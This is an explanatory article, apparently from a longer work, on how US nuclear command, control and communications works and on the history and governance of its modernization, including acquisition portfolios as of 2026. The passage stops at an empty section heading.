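# Modernizing United States nuclear command, control and communications, and the plans to use AI in it

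## What the nuclear command system does and how an order travels through it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a president of the United States would receive warning of a nuclear attack, decide what to do and direct the country's nuclear forces. It includes missile warning satellites and radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and the links that carry coded orders to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Much of this equipment dates from the Cold War or is closely based on equipment that does. The Department of Defense (which since September 2025 has also used the secondary name "Department of War") is replacing many of the main parts. Military leaders want artificial intelligence to help people handle information in the new system, but they want a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

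### Five functions and roughly 250 systems

The main official description of the system is *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*. The department uses "nuclear command and control" for the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and "NC3" for the system that gives the president the means to do so. It lists five functions for NC3: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management.

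Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describe five functions. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces from sensors, field commanders and intelligence. Planning means writing and revising plans for using nuclear and other forces. Decision-making is the consultation that leaders hold when they consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction carries out decisions to execute, terminate or disable, and force management keeps the forces trained, maintained and in position. The U.S. Air Force uses the same five functions in its own NC3 instruction and credits them to a classified Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists,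 uses a list from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that is much the same in substance but gives "receipt and execution of presidential orders" its own entry.

General Anthony Cotton, while he led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, said the nuclear command system's job comes down to knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic and knowing when to stop (quoted in Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). Stopping a nuclear war also takes orders, so the links have to keep working after weapons have begun to explode.

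The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the nuclear command system as "what some estimate as 250" separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the military services, the combatant commands and other parts of the department. This number is a rough estimate. Saltini and colleagues give "more than 200" and Cortino and Murphy "over 250", but both cite earlier editions of the same primer, so these are not independent counts. Most of the systems also serve conventional forces, so a satellite used to send a nuclear order may carry other traffic nearly all the time.

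### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook, requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. Cortino and Murphy apply the same rule to the command system. Operators must be able to carry out a president's order under any conditions, and nobody must be able to launch without one. Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

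The two goals conflict. Requiring a second person to agree, checking a code and putting an electronic lock on the warhead all make a wrongful launch less likely, but any of them can also fail or cause delay when the order is real. Hays gives the example of permissive action links, the coded locks on most US nuclear weapons, whose designers meant them to slow the process down.

The trade is easiest to see inside the warhead, where the department publishes figures. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For a credible accident, such as an aircraft fire, the limit is one in a million. Designers meet these limits partly with "weaklinks", components that are necessary for detonation but fail early under heat or shock, making the weapon inoperable.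 The department acknowledges that designers weigh safety features against performance, and that not every warhead type has every feature.

Few figures on the command system itself are public. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, STRATCOM requires the services to test and report the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message (the coded message that carries a nuclear order) and take every step needed to commit a weapon. This probability is a measure of "always", and an exercise can estimate it by sending practice messages and counting the failures. "Never" is harder to measure this way, because a run of years without an unauthorized launch provides little information about a very small probability.

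### From detection to the president's decision

Suppose Russia launches intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States from its own territory while the US warning system is still undamaged. The Congressional Research Service estimates that these missiles would take around 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines close to US shores might take half that. Everything described below has to happen within that time for the president to have the option of responding before the warheads land.

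The first sign of a launch would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of satellites that the Space Force operates and plans to replace eventually. Their sensors detect the heat of rocket motors. Some satellites match the Earth's rotation, so they watch the same region constantly, while others follow elongated orbits. They detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, during the boost phase, when the motors are still burning. After the motors burn out, the bright plume disappears and the warheads coast.

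Ground-based radars then take up the track. For missiles coming over the Arctic, the important sites are at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in the United Kingdom, whose fields of view overlap across the shortest polar routes. There are other radars in Massachusetts, California and North Dakota, and on Shemya Island in Alaska. A radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon, so its confirmation arrives later than the infrared alarm. The United States has shut down its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which Hays thinks leaves the country more exposed to missiles arriving from the south.

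The system uses both satellites and radars so that two independent sources, working on different physical principles, can confirm an event. This is called dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects the echo of its own radio pulse from a solid object. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it would not produce a missile's radar echo. A satellite and a radar are therefore much less likely to make the same mistake than two infrared satellites are. Hays calls dual phenomenology a requirement of the system, while the Department of Defense says publicly only that two such sources help to clarify the situation and make an assessment as credible as possible. The public documents do not establish whether a commander could report an attack with high confidence based on one source alone.

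Sensor data do not go straight to the White House. The department describes four steps:

1. Surveillance, in which sensors around the world detect and report events.
2. Correlation, in which staff combine those reports with one another and with intelligence.
3. Warning, in which staff test whether the information is valid, using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites.
4. Assessment, a judgment of how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

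The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organization, carries out the last step for North America. The STRATCOM commander assesses possible attacks on US and allied space assets and validates missile warnings for areas outside North America.

Voice calls to the sensor sites guard against false data that enters the computers downstream of the sensors. Using two kinds of sensor does not protect against this. In 1979 an error with a training tape at NORAD introduced such data, producing false signs of a Soviet attack. Officers convened a threat assessment conference but did not escalate it to the next level. To check the data, people had to ask the sensor sites what they were actually detecting.

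If the assessment stands, officers convene an emergency conference with the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. Hays describes early conferences that assess the warning, a missile attack conference once the evidence is stronger, and a final conference that oversees the sending of orders. Each conference follows a script. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the hub, though a president could join from the White House, Air Force One or an airborne command post. The commanders explain what they believe is coming and what the options are.

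The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide, because warning takes up the start of the half hour and sending and carrying out orders takes up the end. Hays puts total warning at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic weapons. These are estimates for planning and argument, since no one has timed the process in a real attack.

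The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes two ways in which such a hurried decision can end in disaster. The president may doubt a real attack and not respond, or may respond to a false alarm by launching missiles that nobody can call back. Neither outcome would break the always/never rule as the department words it. A launch on a false alarm would still be authorized, with an authentic order and every lock opened properly. Preventing that error depends on the quality of the warning and on having the time and willingness to doubt it.

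For this reason people have argued for decades about whether the United States should keep the ability to launch so quickly. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, traced the dispute to a tension inside command systems between different types of risk: critics of quick launch fear a mistake, and its defenders fear that a slower system would weaken deterrence of a deliberate attack. The defenders also point out that a president is free to wait. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and missiles on submarines may well survive a first strike. The Carnegie Endowment attributes part of the danger to a mindset in which the only choices are launching immediately and doing nothing. It argues that this mindset, together with time pressure and confusion, makes both disasters more likely, and it proposes a third option, deciding under attack. The government deliberately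 keeps its plans vague, so outsiders cannot tell whether they center on launching once warning is unambiguous, waiting for the first detonations or riding out the whole attack.

### From the order to the forces

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first set down this rule in 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the president's order.

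A military aide stays close to the president with the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. To give the order, the president reads codes from a card known as the "biscuit" to officers at the Pentagon. The codes confirm the president's identity but do not arm or launch any weapons.

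Staff at the National Military Command Center and STRATCOM then turn the decision into a short, encrypted emergency action message. The message goes out by several routes at once, so it may still get through if most of them fail. These routes include ultra high frequency radio, the jam-resistant Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, and very low frequency radio from aircraft. The crews who receive the message check it against sealed codes they already hold.

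Some communication links would probably fail in a nuclear attack. A nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts or destroys electronics, and it disturbs the upper atmosphere in ways that scatter or block radio signals. The Department of Defense expects some of its links to work through these effects and others to drop out for minutes to hours. In an exchange where missiles fly for half an hour, an hour-long outage could last throughout. The department therefore describes its system as having two layers, one for daily business and a "thin-line" that must keep the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and certain commanders in unbroken contact in every threat environment. Without the thin-line, waiting would be much riskier, because a president who held back might lose the means to respond. Cortino and Murphy caution that experts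 often question whether the links built to survive an attack would actually do so.

Fixed command posts are targets too, so the United States keeps two types of aircraft as substitutes. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can serve as a command post for the president and the secretary of defense. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines in a mission the Navy calls TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"). It also backs up STRATCOM's ground headquarters in a mission called Looking Glass. Programs to replace both aircraft are under way.

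At least one of the four E-4Bs is on alert 24 hours a day, with a watch team, at one of many bases, according to the U.S. Air Force's *E-4B* fact sheet, current as of June 2024. Cortino and Murphy write, incorrectly, that at least one is always in the air. They cite the *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, but it describes an aircraft ready to launch within minutes, and therefore on the ground. The mix-up may stem partly from the Cold War, when Strategic Air Command did keep a Looking Glass plane constantly aloft. Unlike a command post already in the air, one on a runway has to get away before the missiles arrive, so it depends on the same few minutes of warning as everything else.

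The steps after the message arrives depend on the weapon. Crews for the land-based Minuteman III missile, working in underground launch control centers, validate and cross-check the message. They must then act together, because the procedures do not let one person launch alone. If an attack has destroyed the control centers, a crew aboard an E-6B can launch the missiles from the air. Nobody can recall or disable these missiles after launch. B-52H and B-2 bombers can wait on the runway or take off early, and commanders can order them back if a link to them still works.

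Submarines are the hardest to reach because they stay submerged to remain hidden, and seawater absorbs radio waves. The distance over which a signal loses about 63 percent of its strength is inversely proportional to the square root of its frequency. By a textbook calculation, that distance is nearly two meters for a 20-kilohertz signal, which is in the very low frequency band, and under two centimeters for the ultra high frequencies of ordinary military radio. Very low frequency signals therefore reach an antenna some way below the surface. These signals also travel very long distances and hold up well through the disturbance that nuclear explosions cause, which is why the department has been buying new very low frequency receivers for bombers and launch control centers as well.

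A 20-kilohertz radio wave is about 15 kilometers long, so an E-6B has to trail a very long wire to transmit one, and a submerged submarine cannot practically reply the same way. The band also carries data slowly, so it can deliver a short coded order but not support a discussion of it. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell their submarine captains what to do if all contact with home is lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar, so as far as outsiders can tell, they would have to wait for an order.

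## Deciding to replace the system after the Cold War

The United States last upgraded most of this system at once in the 1980s. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, describes the plan that President Reagan's secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, set out for fiscal years 1985 to 1989. Weinberger wanted more mobile equipment, better protection against nuclear effects and more backup routes for messages. Then the Cold War ended, and for about twenty years few senior officials treated the system as urgent.

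### Two decades of delay

In 1992 the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command, which had run its bombers and land-based missiles since the 1940s. STRATCOM took over the planning of nuclear operations, but the bombers and missiles went to Air Force commands that also had large conventional or space missions. The continuous Looking Glass flights had already stopped in July 1990.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 revived interest in keeping the government running through a catastrophe, but Edelman notes that this was brief and barely touched nuclear command. Counterterrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then took up the Defense Department's attention. James Schlesinger, secretary of defense in the 1970s, told reporters that officials had assumed the nuclear mission could take care of itself while they built up conventional forces, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report hammers DOD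 on nuclear oversight* (2009).

The neglect was uneven. The military bought new satellites in these years, but it mostly kept the aircraft and ground networks going with repairs and life extensions. SBIRS replaced an older generation of warning satellites, and AEHF replaced a communications system called Milstar. General John Hyten, then the head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2017 that the nuclear command system was "robust, resilient, and ancient", with some parts dating from the 1960s. He called updating it his biggest concern, ahead of the new submarine, bomber and missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*.

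Keeping old equipment in service longer saved money in peacetime, but Edelman argues that it also left little spare capacity. In 2019, two E-6B relay aircraft had serious accidents, one a ground collision and the other a bird strike. The fleet is so small that such accidents alone can weaken the system.

### The floppy disks

The best-known example of an aging system is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), one of several networks that carry emergency action messages to the forces. *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, found that SACCS still ran on an IBM Series/1 computer from the 1970s and stored data on 8-inch floppy disks. Its software was written in assembly language, low-level code that typically runs on only one make of computer. Spare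 parts were obsolete and hard to find. In a reply published by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), a Pentagon spokeswoman said the system remained in use because "in short, it still works."

The Department of Defense told GAO that it would replace the disks with secure digital cards by the end of fiscal year 2017 and the whole system by fiscal year 2020, for about $60 million. That is a small sum for the department, so cost alone does not explain the long delay.

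The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, nearly two years late. That October, Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* that the Air Force was still looking for a replacement for SACCS itself and that its officers would not discuss the effort. The disks had been a fairly minor problem compared with repairs. When a circuit board failed, technicians could not simply plug in a new one, and might spend hours at a microscope replacing a copper wire. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would have needed years of training to match them. The software was in better shape than the hardware because young Air Force programmers continually rewrote the old code.

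The squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, told Insinna that the system's age made it secure, because nobody can hack a machine that has no internet address. Isolation does block attacks over the internet, but it does not stop an insider or a tampered spare part. The Air Force was also giving up some of this protection. Oakes, in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, described a new data center for the system and a planned move to commercial technology, which would require a permanent security center to watch for intrusions. In the same article, Rossi warned that running commercial systems the way his unit ran the old one would be dangerous.

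### From mishandled weapons to a modernization program

Two mistakes drew attention back to the nuclear mission. In 2006 the military shipped ballistic missile parts to Taiwan, and in August 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying nuclear-armed missiles that should have stayed at their base. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed a task force under Schlesinger to find out what had gone wrong, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Management panel recommends changes*.

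Neither incident involved a failure of command equipment, but the task force concluded that the trouble went well beyond the Air Force. Its second report, *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008), described inattention among senior leaders and scattered responsibility in the secretary's own office. Nuclear spending had fallen to two percent of the Defense Department's budget. The report said some services had "perfected the art of starving a capability" until they could justify dropping its mission. Its examples were weapons, such as the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, but the services also pay for command equipment out of their own budgets, so they have the same incentive to underfund it.

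The task force found no long-range plan for modernizing nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, and it asked for one with specific dates. It also proposed an assistant secretary for deterrence, who would direct the support staff for nuclear command and control. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that a Defense Science Board panel had suggested a similar post in February 2008, before Gates appointed the task force.

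The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objected that the task force had slid from fixing problems into promoting nuclear weapons, and partly blamed the breadth of Gates's instructions. The objection is strongest against the task force's policy advice, such as keeping US nuclear weapons in Europe, and much weaker against its finding that responsibility was scattered.

The commitment to modernize came in stages, and the reasons for it changed across the Nuclear Posture Reviews, in which successive administrations set out their nuclear policy. The Obama administration's 2010 review called for strengthening command and control to give the president as much time as possible to decide in a crisis. Edelman points out that the review did not address specific threats to the system. The same administration began the wider replacement of nuclear forces, partly to win the Senate's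 approval of the New START arms control treaty with Russia. In its 2013 guidance on using nuclear weapons, the administration judged a disarming surprise attack much less likely than before.

By 2018 the official view of the threat had changed. The fact sheet for the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) called modernizing NC3 essential "to stay ahead of current and future threats in space and cyber space." David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official, said that year that the 2010 review had falsely assumed a confrontation with Russia or China was unlikely, according to European Security's *Changing World Situation Requires Resilient Nuclear Posture, DoD Official Says* (2018). Yet the 2018 review kept the Obama administration's modernization programs, including those for command and control. The larger change for NC3 that year was that the STRATCOM commander became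 responsible for the whole system.

In its 2022 review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop. Hays lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions the review set for the system, so planners must be able to revise options as a crisis develops. In 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a panel Congress had set up, urged the government to carry out the existing program fully and urgently, including a "comprehensive modernization" of NC3.

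### Does it take fear to get a president's attention?

Edelman argues that Cold War officials generally neglected nuclear command until a new weapon made them fear decapitation, a strike that would kill the country's leaders and cut their communications before they could order retaliation. Presidents and their closest advisers then got involved and pushed through improvements, but they lost interest when the fear faded.

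In 1961 a Pentagon study group estimated that 35 Soviet missiles, aimed at 14 sites, would have at least a 90 percent chance of destroying the entire higher command of US nuclear forces. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, responded by linking the Pentagon's command center to backups on the ground, in the air and at sea. Later in the decade McNamara became preoccupied with the Vietnam War, and President Johnson canceled a deep underground shelter for senior officials.

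Interest returned under President Carter, when more accurate Soviet missiles made a sudden strike on Washington look plausible. In a 1977 test of the plan to evacuate the president, the helicopter arrived late and most of the other officials on the list could not be found. In a later exercise, the secretary of defense failed to get all the senior commanders onto a secure call. Carter then took part in an exercise and learned that no president had done so before. In 1982 President Reagan watched a simulated Soviet attack cover a map of the United States with red dots, and Weinberger's upgrade plan followed in 1984.

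The argument is most convincing on why command systems are normally neglected. The services had to pay for them out of their own budgets, and they preferred to buy ships, aircraft and missiles. William Odom, a military aide in Carter's White House, also noticed that the government's guidance on how to use nuclear weapons was not connected to how it bought equipment. Someone above the services therefore had to insist that they spend money on command systems.

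The role of fear is harder to establish. Edelman also reports that presidents from Kennedy onward wanted limited options besides a single all-out strike, and those options require a command system that keeps working during a war. Fear of decapitation and the desire for limited options were often reasons for the same decisions, so a handful of cases from one country cannot show how much each contributed.

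The record since 2010 only partly fits Edelman's argument. The government committed itself to modernization while playing down the danger of surprise attack in its own documents. Aging forces, the handling scandals and a treaty vote seem to have been enough to start the program. It then survived changes of party in the White House in 2017 and 2021, which would be surprising if interest came only in short bursts. In the argument's favor, NC3 became STRATCOM's top priority and got a single responsible commander only as officials grew more worried about Russia and China. These documents mostly show what generals and defense officials were thinking, so they are weak evidence about presidents, whose personal involvement Edelman considers decisive.

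Edelman ran the Pentagon's policy office from August 2005 to January 2009, the period that Schlesinger's task force criticized. Franklin Miller, a member of that task force, commented on the study before publication. The two accounts of neglect are therefore not fully independent, though neither is needed to establish the handling failures or the age of the equipment.

### Replacing the parts or redesigning the whole

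The modernization program tends to replace aging parts with newer equivalents rather than rethink how the parts fit together. A new command aircraft will replace the E-4B, for example, and Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS) satellites will replace AEHF. Missile warning mixes the two approaches. In 2024, a senior Air Force official described the next warning satellites, Next-Gen OPIR, to Congress as "a bridge" to a more resilient design with many more satellites.

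The best argument for replacing old equipment with equivalents is its age. Parts run out whether or not a better design is ready, and Hyten warned in written testimony in 2017 that any delay could open a gap in the president's ability to respond. Crews can also test a direct successor against the equipment it replaces. But a successor may have the same weaknesses as the old equipment. Hays calls the present architecture a 1960s-era design not intended for today's range of threats, and argues for modernizing the whole enterprise.

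Antisatellite weapons strengthen the case for a redesign. Russia and China have both tested ground-launched missiles that can destroy a satellite. An attacker would need many more missiles to destroy a large number of small satellites than a few large ones. Using many small satellites helps less against another danger that Edelman raises, a Russian nuclear weapon detonated in space, because its radiation could damage many satellites in low orbits at once. Planners would still want hardened satellites, higher orbits and links that do not pass through space.

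Both approaches carry a risk of cyberattack. Hays expects the move from analog to digital equipment to bring speed and resilience, but also to give attackers new openings in software, radio links and supply chains. Replacing an isolated machine with a networked one can add a vulnerability even if the new machine does the same job. A redesign would let engineers plan security across the whole system, but they would also have far more new software to get right.

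The fourth pressure is the prospect of two large nuclear rivals. Edelman puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and cites Department of Defense projections of nearly 1,000 by 2030 and probably 1,500 by 2035. If the United States retaliated against one rival, it might need to keep enough weapons in reserve to deter the other. Those weapons would be useful only if leaders could still command them, so the system might have to deliver the first order and then keep working through a long war.

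In 2021, China also tested a weapon that appears to have traveled partway around the Earth in orbit before releasing a glide vehicle. Such a weapon could approach from the south and avoid the northern radars. These capabilities make it risky to design the next system solely around a Soviet-style missile attack over the Arctic, though Edelman acknowledges that they do not prove that either country intends to attack.

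Replacing parts one at a time also suited how the department buys equipment. Each service could budget for its own satellites, aircraft or terminals, but redesigning the whole system required someone with authority over all of them.

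## Putting someone in charge of about 250 systems

Even if the Department of Defense only swapped each old part for a newer one, someone would still have to make sure the new parts worked together. A warning satellite is useful only if a ground station can read its data, and a communications satellite only if command posts, aircraft and missile crews have terminals that match its signals. Different offices buy this equipment from different companies, on different schedules.

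### Why the connections need an owner

An example with invented numbers shows why testing each part separately is not enough. Suppose an order has to pass through five pieces of equipment in a row, and each works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The order gets through about 95 percent of the time. A second, completely separate route of the same kind raises this to about 99.8 percent. But if the two routes share one of the five pieces, such as an antenna, the order is nearly five times as likely to fail to arrive as with separate routes. Each program manager could truthfully report 99 percent in both cases, and only someone who studied the whole path would notice the shared antenna.

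Timing can also cause trouble when one office buys satellites and another buys the terminals that use them, because the first office cannot speed up the second. The first AEHF communications satellite went into orbit in August 2010. Command posts were supposed to use the new satellites through a new terminal, known as FAB-T (Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals). According to the Congressional Research Service, General Cotton told Congress in February 2024, more than 13 years after that launch, that the satellites were fully deployed but the command post terminals were only "nearing fully-fielded status". The satellites also work with older terminals, but a command post without the new terminal could not use everything they offered.

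The number of such connections is growing. SpaceNews pointed out in 2018 that the new bomber, cruise missile, land-based missile and submarine would all have to connect to the nuclear command system, which would require a major update of that system.

### A council with many duties and few powers

Congress was the first to try to fix the problem. Some members doubted that the department could give NC3 modernization enough priority. The fiscal 2014 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2013, set up a Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System. Defense One's *Congress Wants Pentagon to Upgrade Nuclear Command and Control* (2013) described the council's job at the time as finding and reducing weaknesses in NC3 technology and overseeing assessments of the system's performance.

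GovInfo's *Armed Forces Policy Council*, an extract from the US Code, contains the text of the law with amendments through December 2022. The council's co-chairs are the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees how the department buys and maintains equipment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy, the STRATCOM commander, the director of the National Security Agency and the department's chief information officer also sit on it. Congress added the director of the White House Military Office in 2022. The law does not reserve a seat for the Air Force or the Navy, which buy much of the equipment, but the secretary of defense can appoint other officers of the department.

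The council oversees the system's performance, vulnerabilities, design and spending priorities. In 2016 Congress specified that the design work includes satellites together with their "associated user terminals and ground segments". The council's oversight therefore covers mismatches like the one between AEHF and its terminals.

Most of the council's tools are for collecting and reporting information. Every quarter, the manager of each program that materially contributes to NC3 must report to the two chairs on the program's requirements, timeline and any delays. Twice a year, the chairs must tell Congress which programs are more than 180 days late. The council also decides each year whether the warning and attack assessment system has met its requirements for availability, survivability and endurance. If it has not, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must tell Congress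 why and present a plan to fix it.

One provision is stronger, but it restrains the department rather than empowering the council. The department must wait a year after the secretary notifies Congress before spending money on any change that would shorten the leadership's warning of a strategic missile attack.

Congress has let some of the reporting requirements lapse. The council had to submit an annual report until January 2021 and now decides whether to send one. The STRATCOM commander must still assess each year whether the president's budget would pay for the required capabilities over five years, but since December 2021 the chairman has not had to forward that assessment to Congress. The fiscal 2024 authorization act then required a new annual assessment of NC3 budgets and created a single budget category for the system.

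### One commander, but not one budget

Four years after Congress created the council, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was still worried that NC3 had no coherent governing structure. He visited STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska in September 2017 and spent about half a day on the subject with its commander, General Hyten, according to Hyten's account to SpaceNews. Mattis ordered a review. Hyten later said Mattis wanted a single officer to be responsible instead of a "committee-like" structure.

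Hyten announced at a conference on July 13, 2018, that he would be that officer, Inside Defense reported. Official accounts differ on who appointed him. A STRATCOM spokeswoman told SpaceNews that month that it was the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, while a STRATCOM news release by Hoachlander (2019) credited the secretary of defense. They may have been describing two steps in the same decision.

The decision gave STRATCOM greater responsibility for operations, requirements (what new equipment must be able to do), and systems engineering and integration (how the parts fit together). It gave the office of the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment responsibility for resources (funding) and acquisition. That office mostly supervises, because the military services still put the programs in their own budgets and manage the contracts.

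If STRATCOM found today that a terminal would arrive three years after its satellite, the commander could insist on the requirement, raise the delay in the council and report that the budget was inadequate. But the commander could not take money from a fighter program to pay for more engineers, or renegotiate the contract. STRATCOM would have to persuade the service to do either, or persuade the under secretary, the secretary or Congress to overrule the service.

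STRATCOM set up the NC3 Enterprise Center to do its share of the work, and declared it ready for initial operations on April 3, 2019. Vice Admiral David Kriete, the deputy commander, said the command was laying the groundwork for an architecture that would serve the country for decades, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM announces initial operational capability of NC3 Enterprise Center*.

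The center's method was to draw up the blueprint first and then look for technologies to fit it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM's New NC3 Center Suggests Program Changes*, an official named Durham-Ruiz said the design had to support the new weapon systems and be flexible enough to adapt to new technologies and threats. Some old systems with more severe supply problems were already getting upgrades to last until the next generation. The magazine described the center as a conduit between senior Pentagon offices, STRATCOM and the services. The center can suggest changes to programs, but a service can reject them.

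According to the Congressional Research Service, House and Senate negotiators wrote in the conference report on the fiscal 2019 authorization act that they expected "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making". In April 2025, six years after the center opened, General Cotton told Congress that an assessment of the NC3 enterprise was still under way, alongside work on the next generation. These public statements describe how STRATCOM designs the system but do not include the design itself, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the services' programs follow it.

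### The largest share belongs to the Air Force

The Air Force had started consolidating its NC3 work before Mattis's review. In 2015 its leaders decided to put that work under a single command, Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles. The command then opened an NC3 center at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, with about 235 new jobs, according to Pampe's *AFGSC stands up Air Force NC3 Center*.

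The Air Force also began to treat its NC3 equipment as one "weapon system", as if it were a single aircraft or missile. Pampe counts 62 component systems, belonging to Global Strike Command and other commands, in 12 kinds of places, including bombers, launch control centers, command posts, tankers, satellites and Air Force One. Grouping them lets one organization track repairs, spare parts and upgrades for all of them, and argue for the whole set's funding. The center's first commander, Colonel Mark Jablow, called the center a focal point for maintaining and modernizing the systems.

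Early results were mixed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, an article on an audit of the effort, reported that the Air Force had come to understand the short-term needs of its 62 systems but had lacked the resources to study the long-term ones.

The same article put the Air Force's share at 70 percent of the department's NC3 systems, a figure Jablow also used. That doesn't match the other published numbers, since 70 percent of 250 systems would be 175 and the Air Force's own count is 62. (SpaceNews took 62 to be the national total, but both Pampe and the article on the audit give it as the Air Force's count.) The people counting must be using different definitions of a "system", and some probably group items that others list separately. The 70 percent figure also predates the Space Force, which became a separate service in December 2019 and now operates the warning satellites, the AEHF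 satellites and the missile warning radars. The safest reading is that the Department of the Air Force, which contains both services, is responsible for most of the system.

Global Strike Command represents the people who use this equipment, but other parts of the department buy most of it. The changes in 2025 and 2026 were to those buying offices.

### New portfolios and new seams

In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to group their programs into portfolios, each under a "portfolio acquisition executive" with more authority than the program executive officers had held. In January 2026 the Air Force announced its first five portfolios, including one for NC3 led by Scott Hardiman, a civilian official. By July 4 the Air Force had named executives for all 17 of its portfolios, and the NC3 portfolio had its headquarters at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts,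 according to the Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*.

In Breaking Defense's *How the Air Force is revamping its acquisition shop with new 'portfolios'* (2026), an Air Force spokesperson gave the reason for the change. The executives were responsible for the results of their programs but did not directly control staffing, contracting or airworthiness approvals, because central offices held those powers. The Air Force planned to transfer powers to the executives to "align responsibility with authority", but in January it was still working out which ones. In July it announced that it was moving key decisions down to the portfolios, but it did not list them.

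It is unclear how much changed in practice. The Air Force already had a program executive officer for NC3, and GovExec (2026) observed that most of the new executives had already been running groups of related programs. The most important power for integration would be moving money between programs, for instance from a satellite that is ahead of schedule to a terminal that is behind, but executives could not get that power without Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Introduce First Acquisition Portfolios in Reform Push* reported in January that lawmakers who write spending bills were reluctant to grant it. Elaine McCusker, a former acting Pentagon comptroller, told the magazine that the budget would not match the new portfolios unless appropriations law changed.

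Even with all these powers, the head of the NC3 portfolio would control only part of the chain from warning to launch. In March 2026 the Space Force created separate portfolios for missile warning and tracking and for satellite communications, whose executives report through its own acquisition chief, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Space Force announces second tranche of PAEs* (2026). General Dale White, who reports to the deputy secretary of defense, supervises the most expensive nuclear weapon programs: the B-21 bomber, the Minuteman III missile and its successor, Sentinel. He also supervises the next Air Force One.

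| Part of the chain | Who buys it, as of mid-2026 | Next level up |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warning satellites | Space Force, missile warning and tracking portfolio | Space Force acquisition executive |
| Communications satellites | Space Force, satellite communication and navigation portfolio | Space Force acquisition executive |
| Air Force NC3 programs | Air Force, NC3 portfolio | Air Force acquisition executive |
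| B-21 bomber | Air Force, bombers portfolio | General White |
| Minuteman III and Sentinel missiles | Air Force, ICBM portfolio | General White |
| Relay aircraft for submarines | Navy | Navy acquisition officials |

The Air Force's announcement lists portfolios and their leaders but not the programs in them, so it does not show which portfolio every terminal and command aircraft belongs to. But the portfolios do not follow the boundaries of the "weapon system" that the Air Force defined a decade earlier, which includes equipment aboard bombers and in launch control centers. Bombers and missiles now have their own portfolios.

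Major General Stephen Purdy, the Space Force's acting acquisition chief, warned in December 2025 that the new portfolios could create "seams" between missions. The Space Force intended to manage them through an existing office for integrating systems. He was speaking about military space programs in general, but a nuclear order crosses the same kind of boundary whenever it passes from an Air Force terminal to a Space Force satellite.

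### Is responsibility still too divided?

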